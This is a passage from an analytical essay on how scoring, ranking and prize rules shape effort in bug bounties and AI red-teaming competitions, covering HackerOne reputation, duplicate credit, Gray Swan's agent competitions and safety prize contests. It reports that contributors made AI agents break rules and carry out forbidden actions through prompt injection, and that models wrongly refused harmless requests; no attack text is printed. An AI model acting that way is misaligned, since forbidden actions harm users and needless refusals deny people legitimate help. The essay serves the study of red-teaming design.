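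Signal also makes guessing less attractive. A contributor who succeeds with 23 per cent of reports, and has the rest closed as not applicable, roughly breaks even on reputation but has a Signal of about −2.3. That is too low for the 90-day board, which requires at least zero. The contributor would need a success rate of 42 per cent to reach zero, and 50 per cent to reach the 1.0 that Node.js requires.

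But an average can also discourage useful reports, because any report that a contributor expects to score below their current average will tend to lower it. To protect a Signal of 6, a contributor should send only reports that are at least 92 per cent likely to be valid. They might then keep quiet about a possible critical flaw because they are only 80 per cent sure of it. The risk is greatest for people with short records. One not-applicable report lowers a Signal of 7 to 4.6 if it follows four valid reports, but only to 6.9 if it follows a hundred. Impact can similarly discourage reports of minor flaws, since a 10-point bounty lowers an average of 40 points per bounty.

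HackerOne reduces the first problem by leaving duplicates and informative reports out of Signal, as its *Signal & Impact* explains. A HackerOne blog post signed johnk, *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, said an earlier revision was partly meant to give "peace of mind" to people whose reports turn out to be informative. The drawback for clients such as Elastic is that their analysts have to check informative reports that do not lower the sender's Signal or reputation.

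A contributor's record may also affect how reviewers judge their next report. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and looked for pairs that described nearly the same problem but had different outcomes. People with higher reputations tended to get the better outcome. In the interviews by Akgul and colleagues, nine contributors, some with strong reputations and some with weak ones, said that clients do not take people without a reputation seriously. If reputation does affect reviewers' decisions, contributors who take an early lead gain further points that they did not fully earn.

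The comparison by Zheng and colleagues doesn't prove bias, however. Two similar reports can deserve different outcomes because they concern different companies or one arrived later. The reputation figures also came from contributors' public profiles, so they may include points earned after the report. An organiser could test for bias by hiding names and scores from the staff who first assess a sample of reports.

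### Making contributors check their reports

Averages penalise invalid reports indirectly. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, asked what would persuade contributors to check their findings before sending them. Invalid reports were common long before AI tools made reports easy to produce. Clients marked 34.5 per cent of reports to Bugcrowd's public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. At HackerOne the figure was 54 per cent before the company began tackling the problem in 2015. It later fell to around 25 per cent, which HackerOne attributed to its minimum Signal requirement and its limits on how many reports people could send.

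In the model of Laszka and colleagues, a contributor spends t hours searching and turns up D(t) possible flaws, of which a share Φ are real. They then spend v hours checking, which is enough to settle whether I(v) of the possible flaws are real. They report everything except the ones that they now know to be false. If each valid report earns a bounty of b and an hour of the contributor's time is worth W, their net gain is

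b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In this formula, checking only lowers the contributor's payoff. Real flaws earn a bounty whether or not the contributor has checked them, and false reports waste only the client's time, so the contributor does no checking.

Laszka and colleagues proposed raising bounties but deducting a fixed amount, δ, for each invalid report. Every false finding that a contributor catches now saves them δ, so they keep checking until

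δ × (1 − Φ) × I′(v) = W

where I′(v) is the number of possible flaws that one more hour of checking would settle. This number falls as the contributor works through the easier cases.

To put their main example in dollars, suppose that a valid report is worth $1,000 to the client, processing any report costs the client $100, an hour of a contributor's time is worth $100, and one possible flaw in five is real. Without a rule about invalid reports, the best bounty is $207. A contributor who can at first settle whether 20 possible flaws an hour are real will begin checking if the deduction for each invalid report is more than 100/(0.8 × 20), or $6.25. For a contributor who can at first settle only 2.5 an hour, the deduction must be more than $50.

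Laszka and colleagues compared this deduction with a minimum accuracy, similar to HackerOne's minimum Signal, and with a limit on the number of reports. The figures below are the largest improvements they found in the organiser's net benefit.

| Rule | All contributors check quickly | Some check slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | +70% | +31% |
| Limit on reports | +55% | +13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | +69% | +52% |

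A minimum accuracy works as well as the deduction when contributors are alike. When they differ, a single standard set to suit quick checkers makes slow ones spend too long checking or drives them away, whereas a deduction lets each person decide how much checking is worthwhile. The limit on reports was also the easiest rule to get wrong, and a badly chosen limit left the organiser worse off than having no rule. None of the rules helped if the bounty was too low.

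These percentages come from a numerical example. In practice, the proposal doesn't penalize someone whose reports are all invalid, because a client can deduct money only from bounties it owes. Laszka and colleagues mention a variant with slightly lower bounties and a bonus for accuracy, but that doesn't penalize such a person either.

HackerOne's 5-point deduction is a similar penalty that doesn't require the client to collect money. It deters only people who value their points. Reputation cannot fall below zero, so a new contributor, who starts with 100 points, has none left to lose after twenty not-applicable reports.

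### Credit for finding a flaw second

Suppose two contributors each work thirty hours and find the same severe flaw. One reports it at noon and the other at two o'clock. On HackerOne, the first gets 57 points if the bounty is in the top band, and the second gets 2. The second contributor worked as hard and was probably about as skilled, but reported later because of slower work or bad luck, as FireCompass's agents often did.

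The number of duplicates also depends on the client. In interviews by Akgul and colleagues, six contributors blamed duplicates on clients who were slow to fix flaws. If a client takes three months to fix a flaw, everyone who finds it in the meantime gets almost nothing, and they can't see beforehand that someone has already reported it. Contributors ranked duplicates among the biggest problems in bug hunting, and some suspect that clients call reports duplicates to avoid paying. Four interviewees said it helped when the client added them to the original report, since this showed that it existed.

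If second finders got full credit, a contributor could pass a finding to several friends and let each of them report it. Partial credit reduces that temptation. Intigriti gives a duplicate one-fifth of the points for the original, so a duplicate of a critical flaw earns 8 points, more than the 5 for being first to find a low-severity one. HackerOne's milestone scheme gives 2 points to each of the first five duplicates, whatever the severity. Intigriti's rule reflects skill better, since finding a critical flaw second still takes more skill than finding a trivial one second.

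The rule on duplicates has some advantages for clients. It gives contributors a reason to search where others aren't looking, and three of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that duplicates were mainly a problem for those who pursue easy flaws. It also rewards fast reporting, which shortens the time an attacker has to exploit the flaw.

However, *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the race to be first often produces reports without essential details, and that not paying for duplicates discourages thorough reports. Ordinary software teams, by contrast, encourage people to reproduce one another's bug reports. A second report may demonstrate the bug more clearly or reveal a worse consequence. An organiser could give extra points for new information in a duplicate while leaving the main bounty with the first finder.

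*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models several kinds of hackers racing to find one flaw in a company's system. The first to find it can either report it for a bounty or exploit it. In this model, a policy that is better at reducing duplicate reports can lower the company's payoff. One possible reason is that nobody knows in advance who will be first, so a penalty on duplicates reduces what every hacker can expect to earn from an honest search.

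### Work that earns no points

Duplicates receive too little credit, and HackerOne reputation gives no points for some other useful work, such as suggesting a repair, teaching others a method, or searching a component thoroughly and finding nothing. A clear write-up raises the score only if it leads the client to accept the report or pay more for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why this matters when the same person does several kinds of work. When an employer rewards one task, workers give up some of that reward by spending time on others. A strong incentive for a task the employer can measure may therefore do harm by drawing effort away from tasks the employer can't. A fixed wage can then be the better choice, even when there is a good, objective measure of output and workers respond readily to incentives.

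For example, suppose that a contributor gives a client 40 hours. They spend x hours searching and y hours writing clear reports and suggesting repairs. Both activities have diminishing returns, and their value to the client is √x + √y. With no score, the contributor cares equally about both and spends 20 hours on each. Now the organiser introduces a score for findings, which makes the results of searching twice as valuable to the contributor. They choose x and y to maximise

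2√x + √y

and spend 32 hours searching and 8 on everything else. The value of the search rises by about 26 per cent, but the total value to the client falls from 8.9 to 8.5.

The result assumes that the contributor's total time stays the same. If the score also leads them to work more than about 44 hours, still divided in the same proportions, the client is better off despite the worse reports. An organiser therefore needs to know whether its ranking adds hours or mostly moves them between activities. This is hard to observe when contributors work from home and choose their own hours, but a fall in report quality as the number of reports rises would be a warning sign.

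When Google raised its top rewards, contributors seem to have moved towards the best-paid flaws, but exceptional reports also became more common. The increase in exceptional reports may be partly because Google's reviewers can add a bonus or make a deduction based on a report's quality, as Wang and colleagues describe. But the higher rewards and the quality adjustments applied at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

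Some platforms include a little of the neglected work in their scores. HackenProof lets a client's team grant extra points for a well-prepared report. HackerOne awards milestone points only if the contributor fills in the field for the type of flaw, and it gives 2 reputation points for retesting a report. These additions work best when someone can easily judge the result, whereas points for a report's length, for instance, would mostly produce longer reports.

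Searches that find nothing are harder to reward with points because the effort is hidden. Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper also covers how to divide tasks between jobs. A client can apply the same idea by leaving open-ended searching to the bounty programme and using fixed-fee assignments, such as HackerOne's Spot Checks, for thorough reviews and advice on repairs.

### Holding back findings, taking risks and refusing help

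A ranking can also affect when contributors report. Someone who is safely ahead this season might save a finding for the next one, or for a live event with larger prizes. The rule on duplicates discourages waiting. Suppose a flaw is worth 57 points today and each day there is a 2 per cent chance that someone else will report it. After 30 days, the contributor has only a 55 per cent chance of still being first, so the finding is worth about 31 points on average. Waiting makes sense only if points will be worth nearly twice as much to them next month.

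If the daily chance is 0.2 per cent, the contributor loses only 3 points by waiting. The incentive to hoard is therefore strongest for flaws that few other people could find. These may also be the flaws that a client most needs to know about, and the client stays exposed to them while the contributor waits.

This kind of hoarding is predicted from the rules, but the documented reasons for withholding a finding are different. Of the 24 contributors Akgul and colleagues interviewed, two said they might not report a possible flaw because they wanted to avoid an argument about whether it was in scope. Another said that frustration with a programme made exploiting flaws more tempting. For these people, clearer rules and better handling of disputes would probably help more than a change to the scoring.

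Theory also predicts that contributors who are behind will take more risks. Suppose a contributor is 50 points short of a prize with a week left. Routine work would almost certainly earn them two low-band bounties, worth 34 points in total. Searching for one severe flaw has a 20 per cent chance of earning 57 points and otherwise earns nothing. The search earns only 11 points on average, but it is the only option that could win them the prize. A contributor in the lead would prefer the routine work.

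That gamble may suit a client who wants severe flaws. A contributor can also gamble by sending doubtful reports, which mainly creates work for the people who check them. Near the end of a season, someone who cares only about a prize that is almost out of reach has little to lose from another 5-point deduction. A lasting record such as Signal should restrain them if they plan to stay on the platform. Like hoarding for rank, this is what the rules would lead a calculating contributor to do, not a documented habit of bug hunters.

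There is better evidence on whether contributors withhold help. Anyone who teaches a rival a useful method risks losing rank and bounties to them, but 22 of the 24 contributors whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that bug hunters often share information. They described people explaining techniques and answering questions, and five said these contacts had led to joint work. Five complained that what people share isn't always useful. Contributors who agree to an interview may be more sociable than most, and the study didn't compare platforms with and without rankings, so rankings may still make some people share less.

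Contributors who share their findings invite competition. One interviewee said of published reports that "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs." A contributor who discovers a new type of flaw therefore has reason to look for it everywhere before explaining it to anyone, and may delay publication for months.

HackerOne's rules reduce the points that contributors lose by working together. Each collaborator on a valid report gets the full 7 points for its acceptance, and their bounty points depend on how they divide the money. Two people close to finding the same flaw can therefore collaborate instead of racing, and neither ends up with only the 2 points for a duplicate. But only people named on a report get this credit, so a contributor who teaches a beginner how to test a login page gets no points for it, even if the beginner finds a critical flaw the next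 day.

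## Scoring AI red teaming and AI safety research

Deciding whether a bug-bounty report is valid can take weeks. In an AI red-teaming competition, the organiser usually hosts the target models, logs every attempt and checks results with software, so contributors can learn almost at once whether they have scored. Contributors also attack the same models during the same weeks, which suits payment by rank. The organiser still has to decide what counts as one success and how to break ties.

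### Five prize rules in one competition

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a competition on its Arena platform with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Contributors tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan calls each success a "break". The organisers hid the names of the 22 models the agents ran on. The rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* let a contributor score only once for each target behaviour on each model, and settled ties by speed. New behaviours arrived in four waves, the first three lasting a week each. The organisers divided the $171,800 prize fund as follows.

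| Prize | Rule | Money | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most breaks | By rank: top 40 in each of waves 1 and 2, top 60 in wave 3, top 100 overall | $86,000 | 50% |
| Shared pool | Divided equally among all breaks | $45,000 | 26% |
| First breaks | $300 to the first person to break every behaviour of a wave on one model | $25,800 | 15% |
| Over-refusals | $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models wrongly refused | $10,000 | 6% |
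| Newcomers | $100 to each of the first 50 new users to score a break | $5,000 | 3% |

A shared pool, which divides a fixed sum equally among all breaks, falls between payment per finding and payment by rank. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks in the first two waves would make each one worth $5 from a pool of $15,000. If the models were harder to break and contributors found only 1,500, each would be worth $10. The payment per break therefore rises with the difficulty of the target, while the total stays fixed. Someone with 20 breaks at $5 earns $100 whether they come 30th or 300th, so people far from the top still have a reason to continue. Casual contributors were at a disadvantage, however, because Gray Swan paid out only when a person's winnings reached $100 and carried smaller sums over to later competitions.

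Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts, about 62,000 breaks and 161 people who won money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, so roughly 8 per cent of them won money. The top ten people on the overall leaderboard won a total of $53,712, which was 31 per cent of the prize fund, and scored at least 14 per cent of the breaks.

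The top five all finished with 924 breaks, which is exactly 21 × 44, so they had probably broken everything that counted, apart from a model or two that joined late. Once people reach the highest possible score, only speed can separate them. Rank was also a poor guide to earnings. Across all the prizes, the person in fourth place won $9,262, more than the winner's $7,332, while the person in fifth won $3,659.

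Each break earned the same credit however hard the model was to break. Contributors needed an average of 68 chats per break on the most robust model and 15 on the least robust. Because a repeated break earned nothing, the leaders eventually had to move on to the hard models, but someone aiming for 80th place could spend the whole month on the easy ones. Microsoft addressed this problem in its Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge by giving more points for harder levels.

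### What a speed tie-break measures

Ties at the top also occurred in a ten-day event that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the event's logs. Most of the 11 puzzles were easy, but the last was much harder.

| Stage reached | Entrants | Share of registrants |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 100% |
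| Solved at least one puzzle | 217 | 43% |
| Solved at least ten | 124 | 25% |
| Solved the last puzzle | 74 | 15% |
| Solved all eleven | 72 | 14% |

Bozdemir and colleagues count as active only the 217 entrants who solved at least one puzzle, and 34 per cent of those solved the last puzzle. That percentage would be lower if it included people who tried the first puzzle and failed. A third of the active entrants shared the top score, so any ranking among them had to depend on something else, such as time.

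Time is a doubtful measure of skill. The median active entrant solved their first puzzle 13.6 hours after the event opened, but only about 19 minutes after launching a puzzle. Most of the delay depended on when people were free or awake. Microsoft broke ties among its top four teams by the average time when each team first solved its levels, which would favour a team that could start when the contest opened. An organiser could instead start each entrant's clock when they open a task. This is fairer to people in other time zones or with day jobs, although an entrant could cheat by first studying the task on a friend's screen.

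The logs also give a rare view of who attempts a hard task. All 124 entrants with at least ten solves opened the last puzzle, and 73 of them solved it. Of the 93 with fewer solves, 47 never opened it and only one solved it. This pattern is consistent with the discouragement effect, but weaker entrants may instead have been stuck on earlier puzzles when time ran out. Bozdemir and colleagues used the number of puzzle launches as a proxy for effort, and active entrants averaged 9.7. A launch may lead to five minutes or five hours of work, so the count doesn't show whether an entrant gave up or ran out of time.

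### Attempts, successes and distinct ideas

A contest held for the 2024 SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning also took failed attempts into account. Some teams built defences to keep a secret hidden in a language model, and others tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that the best attacking team extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts. Of 163 registered teams, 35 broke at least one defence, though some of the others may have entered only to defend. The attackers held 137,063 chats.

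Penalising attempts discourages contributors from trying thousands of prompts by script, but it also discourages them from exploring. An organiser who wants to learn about unfamiliar weaknesses would like contributors to try an unusual idea with a 5 per cent chance of working, but under a rule that favours few attempts, trying it would probably hurt their score. Gray Swan did not penalise attempts, and dealt with scripts by requiring contributors to write every submission by hand.

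Gray Swan's next large agent competition, reported in March 2026, let contributors decide which attempts to have judged. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chat, in which a contributor tries something and sees the agent's response, from a submission, in which the contributor asks for a verdict. The competition ran for three weeks, with 13 models and a prize pool of $40,000. The paper reports the following results, which exclude duplicates and an introductory wave.

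| | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 464 | not given |
| Chats | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | 100% |

Contributors submitted only a quarter of their chats for a verdict, but about seven submissions failed for every one that succeeded. That ratio would overwhelm the people who check reports in a bug bounty. Here it created little human work, because software tested whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action and a language model graded the agent's final reply. Automated judges make mistakes, and contributors can learn to exploit them. In the 2025 competition, contributors could appeal to human judges at the UK AI Security Institute, and if an appeal was accepted, the submission kept its original time.

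An attack can also succeed once by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. If an attack works one time in ten, a contributor who tries it 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, so a leaderboard that accepts one success mostly rewards persistence. If the organiser reruns each submission five times and requires at least three successes, that attack passes less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that works six times in ten passes 68 per cent of the time.

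Success was heavily concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues describe contributions as following a Pareto distribution, in which a small number of skilled people have a disproportionate influence on the total, but they don't give the top contributors' share. They also looked for near-identical attacks in a curated set of 2,679 successes. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

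A board that gives credit for each combination of scenario and model could reward the same idea dozens of times. This suits a developer who wants to know how far a weakness extends, but an organiser looking for new weaknesses learns most from the first example. In 2025, Gray Swan counted breaks by model and behaviour, but required over-refusals to be "meaningfully distinct", which someone has to judge. At the DEF CON security conference it went further and offered four prizes of $250 for the submissions that most impressed a panel. Gray Swan's *def con 33* told "speed demons" to relax because the contest rewarded creativity and persistence.

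### Open doors and vetted lists

In the autumn of 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and the US standards institute NIST ran an online contest open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled and tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as they could from three models. Humane Intelligence then picked the team for a second, in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues, who helped to run the events, say that this open qualifying round produced a team from a broad range of backgrounds, but they don't compare the team's findings with those of a hand-picked team.

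Open entry is harder to justify when a success could be dangerous. For the GPT-5.5 bio bounty, OpenAI invited a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and reviewed applications from others. When Anthropic recruited outsiders to attack the filters that protect its models against dangerous misuse, it screened applicants for effort, skill and ethics. A leaderboard might help assess skill, but it provides no information about ethics and, as FireCompass's purchased ranks suggest, not much about effort.

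### One prize for the first success

The bio bounty offered $25,000 for the first success, which made it a race. A race affects people of unequal skill differently from a contest that counts successes over a month.

Suppose 20 testers search independently, and one is ten times as fast as each of the other 19. "Ten times as fast" means ten times as likely to succeed in any given hour, however long they have already searched. If somebody eventually succeeds, then

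chance of being first = own speed / combined speed of all testers

The combined speed is 10 + 19 = 29. The fast tester wins 10/29 of the time, or 34 per cent, and can expect about $8,620. Each of the others wins 1/29 of the time, or 3.4 per cent, and can expect about $860.

The best tester therefore loses about two times out of three. If the same people were instead ranked by their number of successes, over a period long enough for each slow tester to average three and the fast one to average 30, the fast one would almost certainly come first. A race to a single success depends much more on each tester's own luck, so more of them have a realistic chance of winning.

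Competing may still not be worth a slow tester's time. If each person plans to spend 40 hours on the race, a slow tester can expect to win about $22 an hour. Another four hours would raise their expected winnings by $83, compared with $546 for the fast tester. If there is only an even chance that a winning prompt exists, all these figures halve. NIST noted that at least one attack succeeded against every model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, but requiring a single prompt to work on five questions is much stricter.

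If the 19 slow testers give up, the organiser loses more than you would expect from their small individual chances of winning. If the fast tester alone would need ten weeks on average, all twenty together would need about three and a half. OpenAI also accepted applicants on a rolling basis, which puts late entrants at a disadvantage in a race. With these speeds, someone admitted four weeks after the start would find the prize still unclaimed only 31 per cent of the time.

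OpenAI's discretionary awards soften the all-or-nothing rule only a little, because applicants could not know in advance how much a partial win would pay. The organiser could instead announce five separate prizes of $5,000, one for the first success on each question. If the testers' relative speeds stay the same, a slow tester's expected winnings remain $860, but their chance of winning something rises from 3.4 to 16 per cent. However, the organiser might pay for five narrow prompts and never receive the general one it most wanted.

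A third design pays for every distinct prompt that works, regardless of who succeeded first. The table uses a price per prompt that makes the average bill $25,000 with the original 20 testers, and then adds a second fast tester.

| | One prize of $25,000 | Five prizes of $5,000 | Payment per distinct finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow tester's average earnings | $860 | $860 | $860 |
| The same after a second fast tester joins | $640 | $640 | $860 |
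| Organiser's average bill after the second joins | $25,000 | $25,000 | $33,600 |

When a strong rival enters a race, the other testers can expect to win less. If the organiser instead pays for each distinct finding, the organiser bears the cost of the new entrant and gets more findings in return. Payment per finding therefore protects weaker contributors best, but it depends on a workable definition of "distinct". Without one, a tester could reword a successful prompt 50 times and claim 50 payments.

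Gray Swan's first-break prizes were a compromise, because they divided $25,800 into 86 small races. A contributor who was too slow on one model could still be first on another. But each race was all-or-nothing. If a wave had nine behaviours, someone who was first to break eight of them on a model won nothing from that prize, although those eight breaks counted towards the shared pool and their rank.

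### When nobody can score the work automatically

In 2022, OpenAI held a ChatGPT Feedback Contest for examples of problematic output. Judges gave equal weight to how well an entry explained realistic risks, how novel it was, and how well it pointed to new ways of collecting feedback. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, a study of such programmes written in the first half of 2023, reports that OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes of $500 in credit for its services. The $10,000 total averaged $6.67 per entry, and judging would have taken 375 hours at 15 minutes per entry. One researcher thought that none of the entries gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design. In future, the researcher would ask each entrant for a set of examples that pointed to one underlying problem.

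Judges also introduce errors. Suppose one research proposal is ten points better than another, and each judge's score for a proposal is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of ten points. With one judge, the better proposal wins only 76 per cent of the time. With four, it wins 92 per cent of the time, but the organiser has to pay for four times as much reading. Ranking entrants against each other doesn't remove these errors, because they differ from one proposal to the next.

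Judges can reward entries without ranking them. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, offered prizes for ideas on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. The judges received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, along with 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. The judges could test a proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would fail, so they didn't have to rely on taste alone. They could also reward as many proposals as deserved it, so a newcomer with a decent idea didn't lose money because an expert had a better one.

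The Inverse Scaling Prize, which also opened in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Organisers could run each entry on models of several sizes, so part of the scoring was objective. Reviewers then judged how much the result mattered. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second prizes ($20,000) and no grand prize ($100,000) because no entry met the standard. Under a rank-order contest, the best entry would have won the grand prize whatever its quality. The organisers saved that money, but contributors bore the risk that striking examples would be rare, which is a common shock.

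The results also changed after the prizes were awarded, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on larger models. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four of the tasks. On six others, it fell and then recovered. The winning entries had been accurate for the models available at the time, and learning that a trend reverses is useful too. But judges who wanted to reward lasting trends could not have identified them when the contest closed.

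Safety research lacks several of the conditions that make performance pay work. The organiser may not know the value of a result for years. Months of good work on a hard problem can produce nothing, so results depend less reliably on effort. Researchers who choose their own questions also face different difficulties, so the organiser has no shared target on which to compare them. The Inverse Scaling Prize came closer to meeting these conditions than most research could, because all its entries went through the same tests.

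Rankings undervalue negative findings most. If five teams would each spend 200 hours on the same unpromising method, a clear account of the first team's failure saves the other four a total of 800 hours. Yet that first team would come last in a contest for methods that work. A prize for visible success also draws researchers towards questions likely to produce it, just as a score for findings draws bug hunters away from writing up repairs.

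One format that Rethink Priorities proposed could help. A contributor would first suggest a problem to explore, and the organiser would commit in advance to paying for certain findings, which could include a well-supported negative answer. The organiser would need expertise to judge the plan, but wouldn't have to guess afterwards how important an unexpected result was. This approach is close to a research grant, and shares the weakness that people with a track record will find it easier to persuade the organiser.

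### Are safety bounties worth running?

Rethink Priorities thought safety bounties were worth trying, mainly because they could find talented people, produce striking examples of AI failures and act as a backup to paid auditors. It estimated that a trial could cost $50,000 to $500,000, and recommended that organisers who run bounties regularly build leaderboards to keep people involved. It also estimated that ordinary bug bounties attract one participant for about every $50 in prizes. Gray Swan's two agent competitions each attracted one for about every $86, excluding the cost of building the scenarios and running the models.

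There is some evidence that competitions find talent. In *Introducing the Gray Swan AI Proving Ground*, a June 2025 announcement of weekly challenges, Gray Swan said it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time staff from Arena participants. The top ten in its 2025 competition also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The hiring figures come from an advertisement, and don't show whether the company would have found the same people by other means. Gray Swan opened a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 to find "the next generation" of red-teamers, according to its *Latest News*.

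For most people the money is a minor reward. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Cameron Bettridge, a security engineer at a games company who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. He began for fun and came to think the testing was important. A public record of results is more useful to someone without a job like his, since an employer who knows nothing about AI safety can still understand what it means to place tenth out of 2,000.

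Secrecy weakens that benefit. OpenAI's bio bounty puts all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement, so a contributor who comes close to winning has little to show an employer. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who would have explored a model's failures anyway, and published them, may keep quiet in the hope of a prize. The public and other developers would then know less about the risks than if the bounty had never existed. Its study recommends that organisers announce a disclosure policy in advance and, in the public formats, publish submissions unless they are unsafe.

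Another criticism is that the company whose product is being tested often decides what counts as a flaw. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 on the competition site Kaggle for previously unknown vulnerabilities in two open-weight models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the invitation to outsiders but asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. She noted that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about. Without that list, contributors competing on novelty can't tell whether a finding is a duplicate, a problem bug hunters can also face. The focus on novelty also left aside familiar harms that might not have been fixed. Outside judges, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, address part of the objection, but a sponsor can still influence what is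 in scope.

Rethink Priorities doubted that individual submissions would often make a system safer, partly because developers can't repair a model as quickly as ordinary software. It expected large numbers of examples to be more valuable because they show developers which kinds of attack are easiest. The later competitions fit that expectation. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 event to build a test that developers can use on new models. A scoring rule that rewards many successes across many models is reasonable for that purpose, even if the top scorer is rarely the most original contributor.

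The risks of bounties could come to outweigh their benefits as models become more capable, because rewarding people for drawing out dangerous behaviour may spread harmful knowledge or cause an accident. Rethink Priorities was not confident that bounties would remain worthwhile. It advised organisers to review each year how much access outsiders can safely have, and to stop running bounties if the risk becomes too high.

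## Dividing contributors by skill and setting the prizes

After choosing a scoring rule, an organiser has to decide who competes against whom and how to divide the prize money. Both choices should depend on its aim. A developer that wants one prompt that defeats all its safeguards cares about the best single finding. A company about to release new software wants as many findings as possible. A platform that needs a supply of future experts wants broad participation, so it has to make staying worthwhile for newcomers and people of moderate skill.

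### Pairing people of similar skill

An organiser can reduce skill gaps between competitors by sorting contributors into divisions, where people of similar skill compete only against one another. Suppose four testers have skills of 0, 5, 30 and 35 points. The organiser pairs them and gives $1,250 to the winner of each pair and nothing to the loser. As in the earlier two-person example, the difference in luck within a pair has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the marginal cost of effort is $5 times the effort already made.

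| Pairs | Skill gaps | Share of equals' incentive left | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 5, 30 with 35 | 5 and 5 | 88% in both pairs | 35.2 |
| 0 with 30, 5 with 35 | 30 and 30 | 1% in both pairs | 0.4 |
| 0 with 35, 5 with 30 | 35 and 25 | 0.2% and 4% | 0.9 |

Pairing neighbours gets about 80 times as much effort for the same $2,500 as pairing people 30 points apart. Results improve less, because the stronger testers find a lot even when they barely try. The four results total about 105 points on average when neighbours are paired, compared with about 70 when people 30 points apart are paired.

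The organiser can also pay the two pairs differently. If it offers $1,750 to the winner of the stronger pair and $750 to the winner of the weaker one, each stronger tester's effort rises from 8.8 to 12.3 points and each weaker tester's falls from 8.8 to 5.3. Total effort stays the same because, in this example, an extra dollar of prize money adds the same amount of effort in either pair. An organiser that wants the best single finding would therefore move money to the stronger pair, while one that wants to keep beginners interested would not.

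These gains come from sorting people by skill, and splitting them into smaller groups at random has different effects. *Contest Architecture* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2004) examines an organiser who cannot tell contestants' abilities apart and divides them into groups of equal size. When each extra unit of effort is as hard for a contestant as the last, total effort is highest in a single contest for everyone, but with enough contestants, the highest individual effort comes from a two-stage contest in which the winners of two divisions meet in a final. The final works much like the shortlist of two discussed earlier, since both finalists are probably very able. Splitting people into divisions without a final doesn't raise the highest individual effort.

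Randomly splitting contributors into separate contests can also raise total effort if each unit of effort is harder than the last. But *Optimal contests* (2024) finds that an organiser who can choose any rule for turning results into prizes does best with one contest and as many entrants as possible.

Splitting can also help when contributors have already done the work and are only deciding whether to enter it, as with a prize for existing safety papers. *Contest Partitioning in Binary Contests* (Levy, Aumann and Sarne, 2025) gives an example with four potential entrants. Each knows the quality of their own work, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and entering costs 0.1. The organiser wants the highest total quality after paying for prizes. Its best choice is four contests with one entrant each, unless each additional contest costs more than about 0.16 to run. With only one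 entrant, the prize is just a payment for taking part. The organiser gives up the main benefit of competition, which is that people with poor work stay away, but it no longer needs a large prize to persuade people to enter.

### What the TopCoder simulations predict

Boudreau and colleagues fitted a model to TopCoder's programming contests and used it to simulate designs that TopCoder had not tried. They first simulated increasing the number of people competing in each room from 14 to 25 while keeping each room's prizes the same. The mean score fell by 41 points and the maximum rose by 386.

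Larger rooms also cost less, because there are fewer winners to pay. Boudreau and colleagues put the saving at 56 per cent, but it should be 44 per cent, since 350 people fill 25 rooms of 14 or 14 rooms of 25. If TopCoder instead raised the prizes in proportion to room size, the mean score would rise by 113 points and the maximum by 1,096. Extra money can therefore make up for the discouragement most people feel in a larger group.

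TopCoder already had two divisions, and the data came from the upper one. Boudreau and colleagues simulated splitting that division into two, three or four divisions of equal size. In the simulation, scores rise near the top of each new division, where people have a better chance of winning. With four divisions, the best people in the lowest one score up to 268 points more than before, and the best in the highest one score about 1,500 more.

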